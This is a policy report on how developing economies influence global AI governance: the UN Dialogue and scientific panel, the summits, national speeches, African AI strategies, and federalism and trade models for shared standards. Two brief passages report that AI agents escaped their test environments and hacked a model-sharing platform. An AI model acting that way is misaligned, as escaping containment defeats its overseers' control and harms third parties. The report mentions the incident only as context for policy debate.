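The consultations beforehand probably gave small countries and poor organisations a better hearing. The UN received 1,532 written submissions, and more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). That isn't quite the share from developing economies, since Asia includes Japan and Singapore, but it is far from the pattern in SC 42. In the submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

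### What came out of Geneva

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary in September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
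- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a platform that includes every country.

Although safe AI was one of the four themes, none of these points mentions testing, incident reports or loss of control. Child protection comes closest to a specific safety commitment. The last point, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives in full, calls for "inclusive and interoperable approaches" but doesn't specify which harms they should cover. A government could therefore accept all four points and keep whatever definition of AI safety it already had.

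The distinction between access and capacity is probably the most useful item in the list for developing economies. A Kenyan clinic has access if it can log in to a foreign chatbot, while Kenya has capacity if its own officials can test the chatbot in Swahili, work out why it fails and get the developer to fix it.

The Geneva meeting has so far produced more offers of advice than money. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced a pledge on child safety and a global network for capacity-building. He also pressed for a Global Fund for AI, but he can't create one without contributions. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, had asked the meeting for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress".

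UN agencies also launched a new version of their AI Resource Hub, a website where governments can look up training, fellowships and technical help. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, a UNESCO official counts 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 initiatives involved more than one body. The portfolio consisted mostly of software tools and research products, about 500 of each, and included much less training. A ministry with ten AI specialists may find the directory useful, but it would still have to work out which of several hundred offers would teach its staff to test a model.

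### The scientific panel

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and publishes a report each year. Anyone could apply. The secretary-general drew up a list of candidates, and the General Assembly appointed the members for three years. No more than two members may have the same nationality or employer. One co-chair must come from a developing country. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the International AI Safety Report.

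The bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts to the UN's AI panel and guiding it, while rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The rich countries largely prevailed. The secretary-general had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations but didn't have to accept them. He also had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, which helped researchers from poorer countries whether or not their governments supported them.

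IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the countries of the panel's 40 members. By the World Bank's income groups, 17 come from developing economies, a somewhat higher share than in SC 42 but far below those economies' share of the world's population. Eight members are African, which roughly matches Africa's share of the world's population. Ten come from the EU, which has about one in 18 of the world's people. The members serve in a personal capacity, and a scientific panel needn't mirror the world's population, but having eight African members makes this one more likely to notice if, for example, a model hasn't been tested in Hausa.

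The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months' work. It found that AI use was far lower in the global south than in the global north, according to UN News (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that the panel also estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

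The panel also concluded that the divide between countries comes from differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access. The co-chairs of the Dialogue made much the same point two months later. Developing countries had said this for years, so the panel may not have changed any minds, but a government can now cite a UN scientific body when it asks for help with testing.

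In Geneva, panel member Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, linked the concentration of computing power and frontier models to weaknesses in safety work. According to Wang and Chen (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, an article from China's state news agency, he said that countries in the global south generally lacked capacity in technical assessment, security audits and standard-setting, and that China was helping to fill the gap. His account of the gap fits other evidence on countries' readiness, but his praise for China deserves more caution because he heads a Chinese institute and Chinese state media reported his remarks.

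The panel makes no policy recommendations, because its co-chairs think that doing so would politicise its evidence. It can report that most African countries can't audit a frontier model, but it won't recommend that anyone pay for auditors. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence. The panel's speed may be another weakness. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over an assessment, which allows many rounds of review, although a report on AI that took so long would be useless by the time it was published.

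### The summits

The host of an AI summit chooses the themes and guests and leads the drafting of the declaration. India became the first developing economy to host one when it held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, after co-chairing the Paris summit with France a year earlier. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with the 28 countries and the EU that signed the Bletchley declaration in Britain in 2023. The United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris.

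The declaration reflects India's choice of subjects, covering access to AI, skills, economic growth and energy use as well as trustworthy AI. It welcomes a charter for spreading AI resources more widely and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice for AI safety. All of this is voluntary, which partly explains the long list of signatories, since governments lose little by endorsing a text that doesn't bind them.

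The New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, a separate set of promises from companies, may do more for safety in developing economies. Major developers agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop benchmarks in more languages, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Abhishek Singh, who runs India's AI programme, complained that most benchmarks were in English although India has 22 official languages. Good data on use could also help researchers compare how much harm the same model does in different countries.

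India can reasonably claim these commitments as an example of its influence. As the host, with a market of 1.4 billion people, it wanted something specific, and the companies publicly agreed to it. They may not keep their word, however. Singh himself wondered how to "enable compliance", and Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the same audience that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

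Developing economies have less to bargain with when they are guests at other countries' meetings. France involved India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt in discussions at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, but the G7's own leaders produced the nine declarations. The chief executives of several frontier AI companies also joined a working lunch there, and a president from a developing economy may have found them more useful to talk to than the other leaders.

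### Kenya and the network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes is much smaller and more technical. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they gave it a name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. The new name fits joint testing better than debates about which harms count.

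No other developing economy had joined by February 2026, when Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, described his country as the network's only member from the global south. Kenya has nevertheless changed what the network does. The ten fraud tasks it wrote for the exercise on AI agents are among the clearest examples of a developing economy influencing an international safety test. Writing them took only a few people and cost far less than sending a delegation to every summit.

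One member can't speak for all the others, though. Kenya has a lot of experience with mobile-money fraud but no particular reason to consider caste or prenatal scans. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, pointed out in New Delhi that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. If membership requires an institute, those countries can't join, however willing they are to help.

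### Regional bodies and a network of researchers

Developing economies have the most control over a document when their own regional organisation writes it. African governments didn't need anyone else's consent to mention damage to indigenous knowledge in the African Union's non-binding AI strategy, but the strategy gives them no power over a developer in California. The union has also been a permanent member of the G20 since 2023, so it will have a seat when Britain tries to get that group to agree on principles for frontier AI.

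South-East Asian countries decided to create a regional AI safety network, and Malaysia used its year as chair of ASEAN, in 2025, to set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network. In Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Gobind Singh Deo, the Malaysian minister responsible, says he wants the network to keep discussion of risks going when governments change, help countries enforce standards that would otherwise be strong only "on paper", and track the next generation of technology. He names online fraud, scams and deepfakes as immediate concerns. Countries with only a few specialists each could test for these together, but the network is too new for anyone to know whether they will.

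BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia, has taken part by issuing statements. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue the next month, but countries had been negotiating over it long before the summit, so the statement probably added support to a plan already under way.

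Researchers have also organised themselves. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which began at the New Delhi summit, is an alliance of research and civil society groups, not governments. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. They planned five projects for the first year:

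- benchmarks for AI in several languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in incident reports;
- guidelines for governments that buy AI;
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs;
- tests of AI tools for doctors and other health workers.

At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a problem such work might find. In local languages, a pregnant woman whose waters have broken may use a phrase that literally means "thrown away water", and a system that takes the words literally could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said her organisation worked on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Both points support local tests more than a separate definition of AI safety.

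The network has no power over companies. It may have the most influence through the guidelines for buyers, because a health ministry can put a language test into a contract without waiting for an international agreement.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre and sits on the UN panel, worried that too many networks were starting at once. The calendar for mid-2026 supports his concern. A government that wanted to follow the main meetings would have had to send people to Washington on 25–26 June, to three overlapping events in Geneva on 6–10 July and to Shanghai on 17–20 July. Rich countries can staff all of these, but a small ministry has to take its best people away from work at home for each new forum meant to include it.

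### What Washington and Beijing will accept

The United States objected strongly to the panel and the Dialogue in February 2026, although it had not stopped the General Assembly from creating them. It demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The American delegate also said that her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reports.

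The vote showed that developing economies can carry a decision at the UN against American opposition, at least when most rich countries agree with them. But they can't make the United States, which has three-quarters of the leading computing power, take any notice. The White House adviser it sent to Geneva spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent from the Dialogue or on its margins. That is slightly too strong if it means that no American official took part, but it fairly describes the country's commitment.

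China supports the UN process and has urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". It is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it presents as a way to help countries develop their own AI. Li Qiang, the premier, proposed the organisation in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Experts at a Brookings discussion that month noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and thought the organisation offered more show than clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing models that anyone can download.

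The American counterpart, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, and the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement in favour of growth through AI. The Brookings experts also doubted what Pax Silica offered, since it had no public plan and little money for its ambitions. Many of its members mainly wanted assurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, after the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

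Competition between the two powers gives smaller countries some choice. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador helped chair the UN Dialogue. But while each power offers access, investment or training, neither offers other countries a say in how its companies test their models. An agreement that both would sign is likely to cover skills and infrastructure, which they can compete to provide, but not mandatory tests or limits on frontier AI.

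### How observers judged the Geneva meeting

Participants in the Brookings discussion were mildly positive. More than one considered Geneva the first real chance for governments from the global south to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what it would lead to.

Civil society groups welcomed the Dialogue but had reservations about how it worked. In a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions said that women and Indigenous peoples were insufficiently represented and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly to each other. They made three modest requests for the next meeting: at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, a way for people who can't attend or don't get to speak to contribute, and help with visas, since a researcher from Kampala who has no visa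 can't attend.

They also made demands on content, asking the co-chairs to make a "precautionary approach" the baseline for developing and using AI, and to call for bans or moratoriums on uses such as mass biometric surveillance and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from biological weapons. Neither demand is among the four areas of agreement. The summary is closer to what they asked for on human rights and the protection of children, but so many participants raised these subjects that this can't be attributed to the coalitions alone.

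Aneja and Gupta make a more basic complaint, that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms but there is no means of turning this evidence into obligations. They criticise the assumption that more access to AI is always good for poor countries, and they regret that the meeting said little about surveillance or about which companies and governments cause the harms. They also wanted it to discuss AI in war, but the General Assembly had excluded that topic from the start. They propose permanent regional forums with the money and authority to shape the agenda, backed by mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits on AI. The forums look feasible, but enforceable limits would need the consent of the governments that have just refused to give the UN any such authority.

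*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, looks for something that governments could agree on. It finds that human rights divided the participants, since some statements relied on them and others, including that of the main bloc of developing countries, never mentioned them. It considers access to technology, together with the ability to govern it, a more promising basis for agreement. This is a realistic reading of the statements, but an agreement on those terms would leave developing economies with better tools and no greater say over how developers make those tools safe.

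The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the presence of every country, the Dialogue's main strength, makes the forum legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. The UN defends its decision not to negotiate in Geneva by saying that it let countries take part as equals. This argument has some merit, because a delegation of two would have faced delegations with dozens of lawyers in a negotiation over wording. But since no country negotiated the text, none has promised to follow it.

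### What is fixed for 2027

Governments will have to negotiate at the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The resolution requires the Dialogue's co-chairs to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Developing economies could use these talks to get local-language testing or shared incident reports into a text that other governments accept. The United States and China will also have a reason to take part seriously, if only to keep out provisions they oppose.

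The co-chairs will be Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The UN counts Saint Kitts and Nevis as a developing country, but the World Bank classes it, like South Korea, as high-income, so neither co-chair will come from a low- or middle-income country. Saint Kitts and Nevis is still a small island state, and it probably has as much experience as most countries of attending meetings arranged by larger ones.

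The panel's next annual report will inform the New York meeting, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and organisers had gathered proposals for its aims by April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*.

The common understandings will then go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the Dialogue and the panel. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the review to September 2027. The General Assembly may also decide then whether to continue the two bodies. Panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the resolution sets no place or date for a Dialogue after the one in New York.

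## Do developing economies want the same thing?

Developing economies will have more influence over the UN talks in New York in May 2027 if they agree on what they want. Their leaders' speeches at the UN in September 2026 suggest that most want access to AI, help building skills and a part in writing the rules. They disagree about what the rules should contain, and some would prefer very few.

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements to the General Assembly that month, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix collected the views of 11 governments, three of them from high-income countries (Japan, South Korea and Barbados). They probably favoured striking lines, so their selection shows the range of views better than it shows how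 common each one is.

### A treaty, or no rules in advance

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called a common legal framework for AI "long overdue" and urged governments to move faster towards a binding UN convention. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, said national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border, as IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports.

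Javier Milei, Argentina's president, took the opposite view. He said government control over AI innovation gave some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". His government would not regulate in advance and would offer tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. A strict treaty might require a company to test, before release, whether its agent could empty a customer's bank account by mistake. Argentina would wait until such cases had happened before regulating, and because liability is limited, the customer might recover only part of the money. Türkiye and Argentina have broadly similar incomes per head, so wealth does not explain their disagreement.

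Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her condition concerns how the rules are made, regardless of how strong they are. A treaty drafted by five powers would not meet it, even if it protected Barbadians well.

IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and ways of using them. He also warned that misuse of AI could worsen bias. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India and UN Peacekeeping* describes the country's approach to AI as MANAV, the Hindi word for "human" and an acronym whose first three letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance and national sovereignty. A right to build and use AI is not quite a right to decide alone what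 counts as safe, since some of its dangers cross borders.

### Pakistan and Nigeria on slowing down

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, addressed the Security Council on 23 September at its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The UN's scientific panel had just described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Dar said humans must remain in control of limiting the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

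For example, a few governments might agree to require a licence for training any model above a certain size, on conditions that only today's leading companies could meet. This might make everyone safer, but it would also stop a Pakistani laboratory from catching up and leave Pakistani hospitals paying whatever foreign suppliers charged.

Dar proposed taking such decisions in UN forums open to every country, instead of leaving them to "a handful of companies or capitals". The United States is unlikely to accept this. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Pakistan may therefore have to choose between limits set by a few countries and no limits. It has become a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which isn't a universal body either.

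Kashim Shettima, Nigeria's vice-president, was blunter when he delivered President Bola Tinubu's statement: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI "to wage war" but stressed what it could do for healthcare, education and farming. This position is compatible with safety rules. Nigeria could oppose a slowdown in frontier research and still keep a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Hausa out of its clinics. According to Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), Shettima also called restoring trust in international institutions the session's "sacred duty", so he was not rejecting international cooperation.

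### Minerals, data centres and a share of the benefits

Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" for AI. He linked this to the continent's minerals, which he wanted African countries to process at home instead of exporting raw. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said the digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide". She supported the UN Dialogue and a proposed fund for building capacity, and also raised minerals, including cobalt.

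Minerals give these countries something to bargain with. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it restricted exports to raise the price. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so the restrictions put more pressure on carmakers than on AI developers. A minerals deal might bring the country a refinery or a data centre, but it seems less likely to get a test in Congolese languages into an international standard.

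Access also means different things to countries at different stages. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Malaysia already hosts many data centres, and its foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, was more concerned about the terms. He objected to developing countries supplying the water, energy and land while most of the profit went elsewhere, and said they should be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets".

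### What African governments write and say at home

UN speeches are short and aimed at other governments, so national strategies give a fuller picture, at least for Africa. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the union issued between 2023 and 2026. They read every document in full and rated it by hand, because there were too few for statistical methods. They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific the plans were.

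All 14 strategies got the top rating for emphasis on development. Their attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

The speeches and statements varied too. Iluobe and Selvan classed Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda as "Development Champions", whose leaders said little about risk, and Kenya, South Africa, Morocco and the African Union as "Governance Advocates". Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda fell in between. Leaders' speeches did not always match their country's strategy. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety but its speeches scored low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

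Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to AI safety. Their ratings only partly support this, since half of the strategies scored medium-high or high. The neglect is clearer for what they call structural safety, which covers the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. They found little sustained discussion of these risks in any of the documents. The governments focused on more immediate risks, such as disinformation, bias, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and job losses.

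The ratings are rough. Iluobe and Selvan do not report that a second reader checked them, and they left out some material because of language barriers. They rated each government on about three speeches or statements, so a single one could change a country's label. They don't mention biological weapons when describing either kind of risk, so the ratings are little help in judging how seriously African governments take that danger.

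### A choice or a shortage?

A government might say little about loss of control because it has considered the subject and decided that other things matter more, or because nobody in the ministry has had the time or training to consider it. Foreign governments should respect a deliberate choice, but they could help with a shortage of trained staff.

There are good reasons for this choice. Officials in Benin can do very little about what happens in a Californian laboratory, but they can act against a lending app that harasses its customers. Iluobe and Selvan add that disinformation and privacy breaches have identifiable victims, who pressure politicians, and that regulators already have ways to deal with these harms. Concentration of power is a more diffuse problem and harder to write policy for.

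They also discuss the idea that safety is a luxury that poor countries will attend to once they have met more basic needs. They consider this explanation incomplete, partly because disinformation and job losses are already happening. This objection is stronger for the risks the strategies already discuss than for the ones they neglect, although Iluobe and Selvan argue that dependence on foreign technology is building up now too. Income is also a poor explanation because Ethiopia and Rwanda both scored well above Egypt on safety, although Egypt is considerably richer per head.

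A shortage of people and information seems more likely than a deliberate choice to explain why the strategies don't discuss large-scale risks. A ministry that had deliberately left frontier AI to others would probably have written down why, or asked to see their test results. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed a text on frontier AI that Finland and Norway presented to other leaders, so the lack of discussion in African strategies doesn't mean that African governments oppose such rules. Most of the strategies also predate the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. This evidence is indirect, and interviewing the officials who wrote the strategies would be a better way to find out.

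### Human rights in Geneva

The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 countries, has the broadest claim to speak for the developing world. According to a legal analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the group's statement at the UN Dialogue in Geneva did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. But one of the group's members, Uruguay, joined the EU and Australia in asking for AI "grounded in international human rights law". The World Bank classes Uruguay as a high-income country.

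A bloc that large can only say what all its members will accept, so it may have left out human rights to reach agreement. Türkiye and Japan did not mention them in their statements either. Japan's constitution protects human rights, so omitting them from a statement is weak evidence of hostility. Türkiye's case also suggests that a government can want a binding treaty on AI without putting human rights at the centre of it.

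The phrase would still matter in a definition of AI safety, because one based on human rights could count police surveillance with facial-recognition cameras as a harm even when the cameras work as intended.

Some civil society groups went well beyond Uruguay. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls for development based on human rights and makes five demands:

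- end "AI extractivism", in which poor countries supply labour, minerals, energy and water but have little say over AI or share in its benefits;
- apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which every country has duties but some have heavier ones;
- stop companies escaping responsibility for harm in the supply chains of data and AI;
- write rules on data that are fair between countries;
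- invest in public computing power for the whole world.

Most developing economies would welcome the computing power. The demand about companies conflicts with Milei's promise of limited liability. The climate principle could be awkward for China, which has long claimed the lighter duties of a developing country in climate talks. The two groups say a handful of American and Chinese corporations dominate AI and control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. If duties depended on computing power, China would have some of the heaviest.

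None of the five demands concerns testing frontier models, whereas other civil society coalitions in Geneva called for bans or moratoriums on AI that increases the threat from biological weapons. Raman Jit Singh Chima, of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), told the meeting that governments were still trying to get digital governance right when they came under pressure to "leapfrog" to AI (APC, 2026). Many African policymakers use the same word hopefully, to mean that AI will let their countries skip stages of development, as mobile phones did.

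### Is there an alternative definition of safety?

Nearly all of these governments want access to AI, people who can build and check it, and a say in the rules that others write. They can agree on all of this and still differ on which harms count as AI safety issues. For example, officials from Argentina and Türkiye could take the same course in testing AI agents but disagree about whether the law should require those tests.

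Dependence on foreign suppliers is the closest thing to a harm that developing economies agree on. The leaders of Belize and Pakistan, the Malaysian foreign minister and the civil society groups all described some form of it. A clinic that relies on a foreign chatbot is vulnerable if the developer raises the price or withdraws the model, even if the chatbot gives good medical advice. An inspector could check for this, for instance by asking whether the clinic could switch to another model within a week. But most of the speakers presented dependence as an issue of fairness and development, and only some would want to call it a safety risk.

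Developing economies therefore have no single "Global South" definition of AI safety. A definition that covered job losses and cultural damage would suit the African Union, but Milei would see it as a licence to regulate. One based on human rights would suit Uruguay but go beyond anything the Group of 77 said in Geneva. Rich countries are divided as well. In the same week that the United States rejected global governance, Germany's foreign minister called for common safety requirements for the most capable models, a subject on which Kenya's position is closer to Finland's than to Argentina's.

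In the New York talks, the Group of 77 will probably negotiate as a bloc and concentrate on what its members agree on, which is mainly money, training and computing power. Members that want more, such as Uruguay on human rights or Kenya on tests of frontier models, will need partners outside the group. Many of the most likely partners are rich countries.

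## How can national definitions fit within common standards?

Kenya's president has signed a call for common rules on frontier AI, and Kenyan testers have written their own questions about mobile-money fraud. These efforts are compatible because a country can share some parts of its definition of AI safety with others, such as a test of whether AI will help with biological weapons, and decide the rest alone. The difficulty is choosing which parts to share and making the arrangement work with a small staff.

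### When to decide alone

Economists who study federalism ask a similar question about towns, provinces and nations. The best-known answer is the American economist Wallace Oates's "decentralization theorem" of 1972. Under the theorem, letting each place choose its own level of a public service is better than giving every place the same level if needs differ, one place's choice doesn't affect its neighbours and a larger supplier wouldn't be cheaper, according to *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025). For example, a town can choose its own street lighting, but it can't control its air quality if smoke drifts in from the next town.

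Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gave a rule of thumb for regulation as well as spending: a decision belongs at the lowest level of government that covers both its benefits and its costs. He stressed that this was not a firm principle, since people in one country may treat as local what people in another treat as national.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Two countries each limit how many harmful answers a medical chatbot may give per 1,000 questions. Country A has plenty of doctors and wants a limit of 2. Country B has few, so many of its patients would otherwise get no advice at all, and it wants a limit of 6. Let each country's loss be the square of the distance between the limit it has and the one it wants, so that a large mismatch hurts far more than a small one. A common limit of 4 then costs

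(4 − 2)² + (6 − 4)² = 4 + 4 = 8.

With separate limits, neither country suffers a mismatch, but companies have to meet two sets of rules (divergence), and harm from the laxer country may reach the stricter one (spillover). Separate limits are better only if the losses from divergence and spillover add up to less than 8. If divergence causes a loss of 3 and spillover a loss of 1, the countries should decide separately. If the chatbot could help someone start an epidemic, and the loss from spillover were 20, they would do better with a common limit, even though neither likes it.

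The combined loss from a common limit rises quickly with disagreement. If the limit is halfway between the two countries' ideals, the loss is half the square of the gap, so gaps of 2, 4 and 8 produce losses of 2, 8 and 32. The loss also depends on who sets the limit. If Country A dominated the committee and got its preferred limit of 2, Country B would lose 16 and Country A nothing. Separate limits would then be better as long as the combined loss from divergence and spillover was less than 16. The narrow leadership of SC 42 is therefore a bigger problem for standards that set thresholds than for standards that define vocabulary.

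Nobody has measured these losses for AI, and adding them up gives a loss in a rich country the same weight as an equal loss in a poor one. This method also assumes that each government wants what its people want.

A common authority could in theory give Country A its 2 and Country B its 6. Oates argued that central bodies rarely manage this because they don't know enough about what people in each place need and come under political pressure to treat everyone alike. An international committee would have both problems, probably to a greater degree.

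Oates thought there was only weak evidence for the race to the bottom that critics of local choice often fear, in which governments weaken their rules to attract companies. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states, and the handful of studies he reviewed found no fall in spending on pollution control and no decline in environmental quality. This is only mild reassurance about AI, because federal environmental law still applied to those states, and a developer can move a model to another country more easily than a manufacturer can move a factory.

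### A common core with national additions

Countries could combine national and common standards by accepting a short list of shared requirements that any country may add to. If Countries A and B agreed that no chatbot may give more than 5 harmful answers per 1,000 questions, Country A could keep its stricter limit of 2. Country B would have to lower its limit from 6 to 5, so the loss from mismatch would be 1 instead of 8. Companies would still face two limits, and some spillover would remain.

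Economic theory gives this design some support. *Tobin Meets Oates* compares several ways of dividing public services between levels of government when people also care about what others receive. For a relevant range of such preferences, the most efficient system is a central minimum that local governments may exceed with their own money.

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) propose a "common backbone" of shared AI standards with room for local adaptation. They model it on TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet, which let very different networks connect because they prescribed so little. The comparison seems too hopeful, because networks had to follow TCP/IP to join the internet, whereas chatbots work without common standards. Roberts and Ziosi add that companies usually need outside pressure to adopt standards that limit harm.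 Google's charitable arm paid for the report by Faveri and colleagues, and Google would benefit from having fewer sets of rules to meet.

The contents of the core matter as much as its length. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that countries should produce compatible evidence rather than adopt identical laws. It recommends common categories for incidents, records that investigators in different countries can read, a reliable way to identify the model involved, and warnings that cross borders. Its test is whether investigators can follow an incident from one country to another without losing track of who was responsible. A government could accept these recommendations without changing its view of which harms count.

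A core can also be too detailed. The EU's INSPIRE directive was meant to make countries' environmental data compatible, but Faveri and colleagues found it too rigid to keep up with changing technology, which led to expensive rework and patchy adoption. A core that specified today's test questions for chatbots could easily become outdated in the same way.

### Food: stricter rules need a scientific reason

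Food safety has combined national rules with international standards since 1995, under a World Trade Organization agreement on health measures for food, animals and plants. The WTO secretariat introduces the agreement with the problem of how a country can ensure that its food is safe by the standards it considers appropriate. A national rule that conforms to the international standard automatically counts as necessary to protect health. The agreement's text, reproduced by the FAO, the UN's food agency, lets a country demand more protection if it has a scientific justification. It also allows provisional measures where the evidence is insufficient.

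The agreement gives a country a clear way to defend a strict rule, but it could not settle the dispute over hormones in beef. Europe kept its ban after losing the case in 1998, and the United States responded with extra duties on European goods. The two sides did not settle until 2009. A small exporter facing the same duties probably could not have held out for a decade, as Europe did.

The scientific test would also suit some AI harms better than others. Nigeria could justify a stricter rule on medical chatbots with a study of their errors in Hausa. India would find it harder to prove scientifically that a program should not reveal a person's caste, because the objection is partly moral. Even for food, *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement* warns against an overly "judicialised" use of the agreement's scientific requirements.

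### Aviation: countries may differ if they tell the others

Aviation has a looser rule. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets international standards, but Article 38 of its founding convention lets a state depart from them if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule necessary. The state must notify the agency immediately, but it doesn't have to prove that its rule is better.

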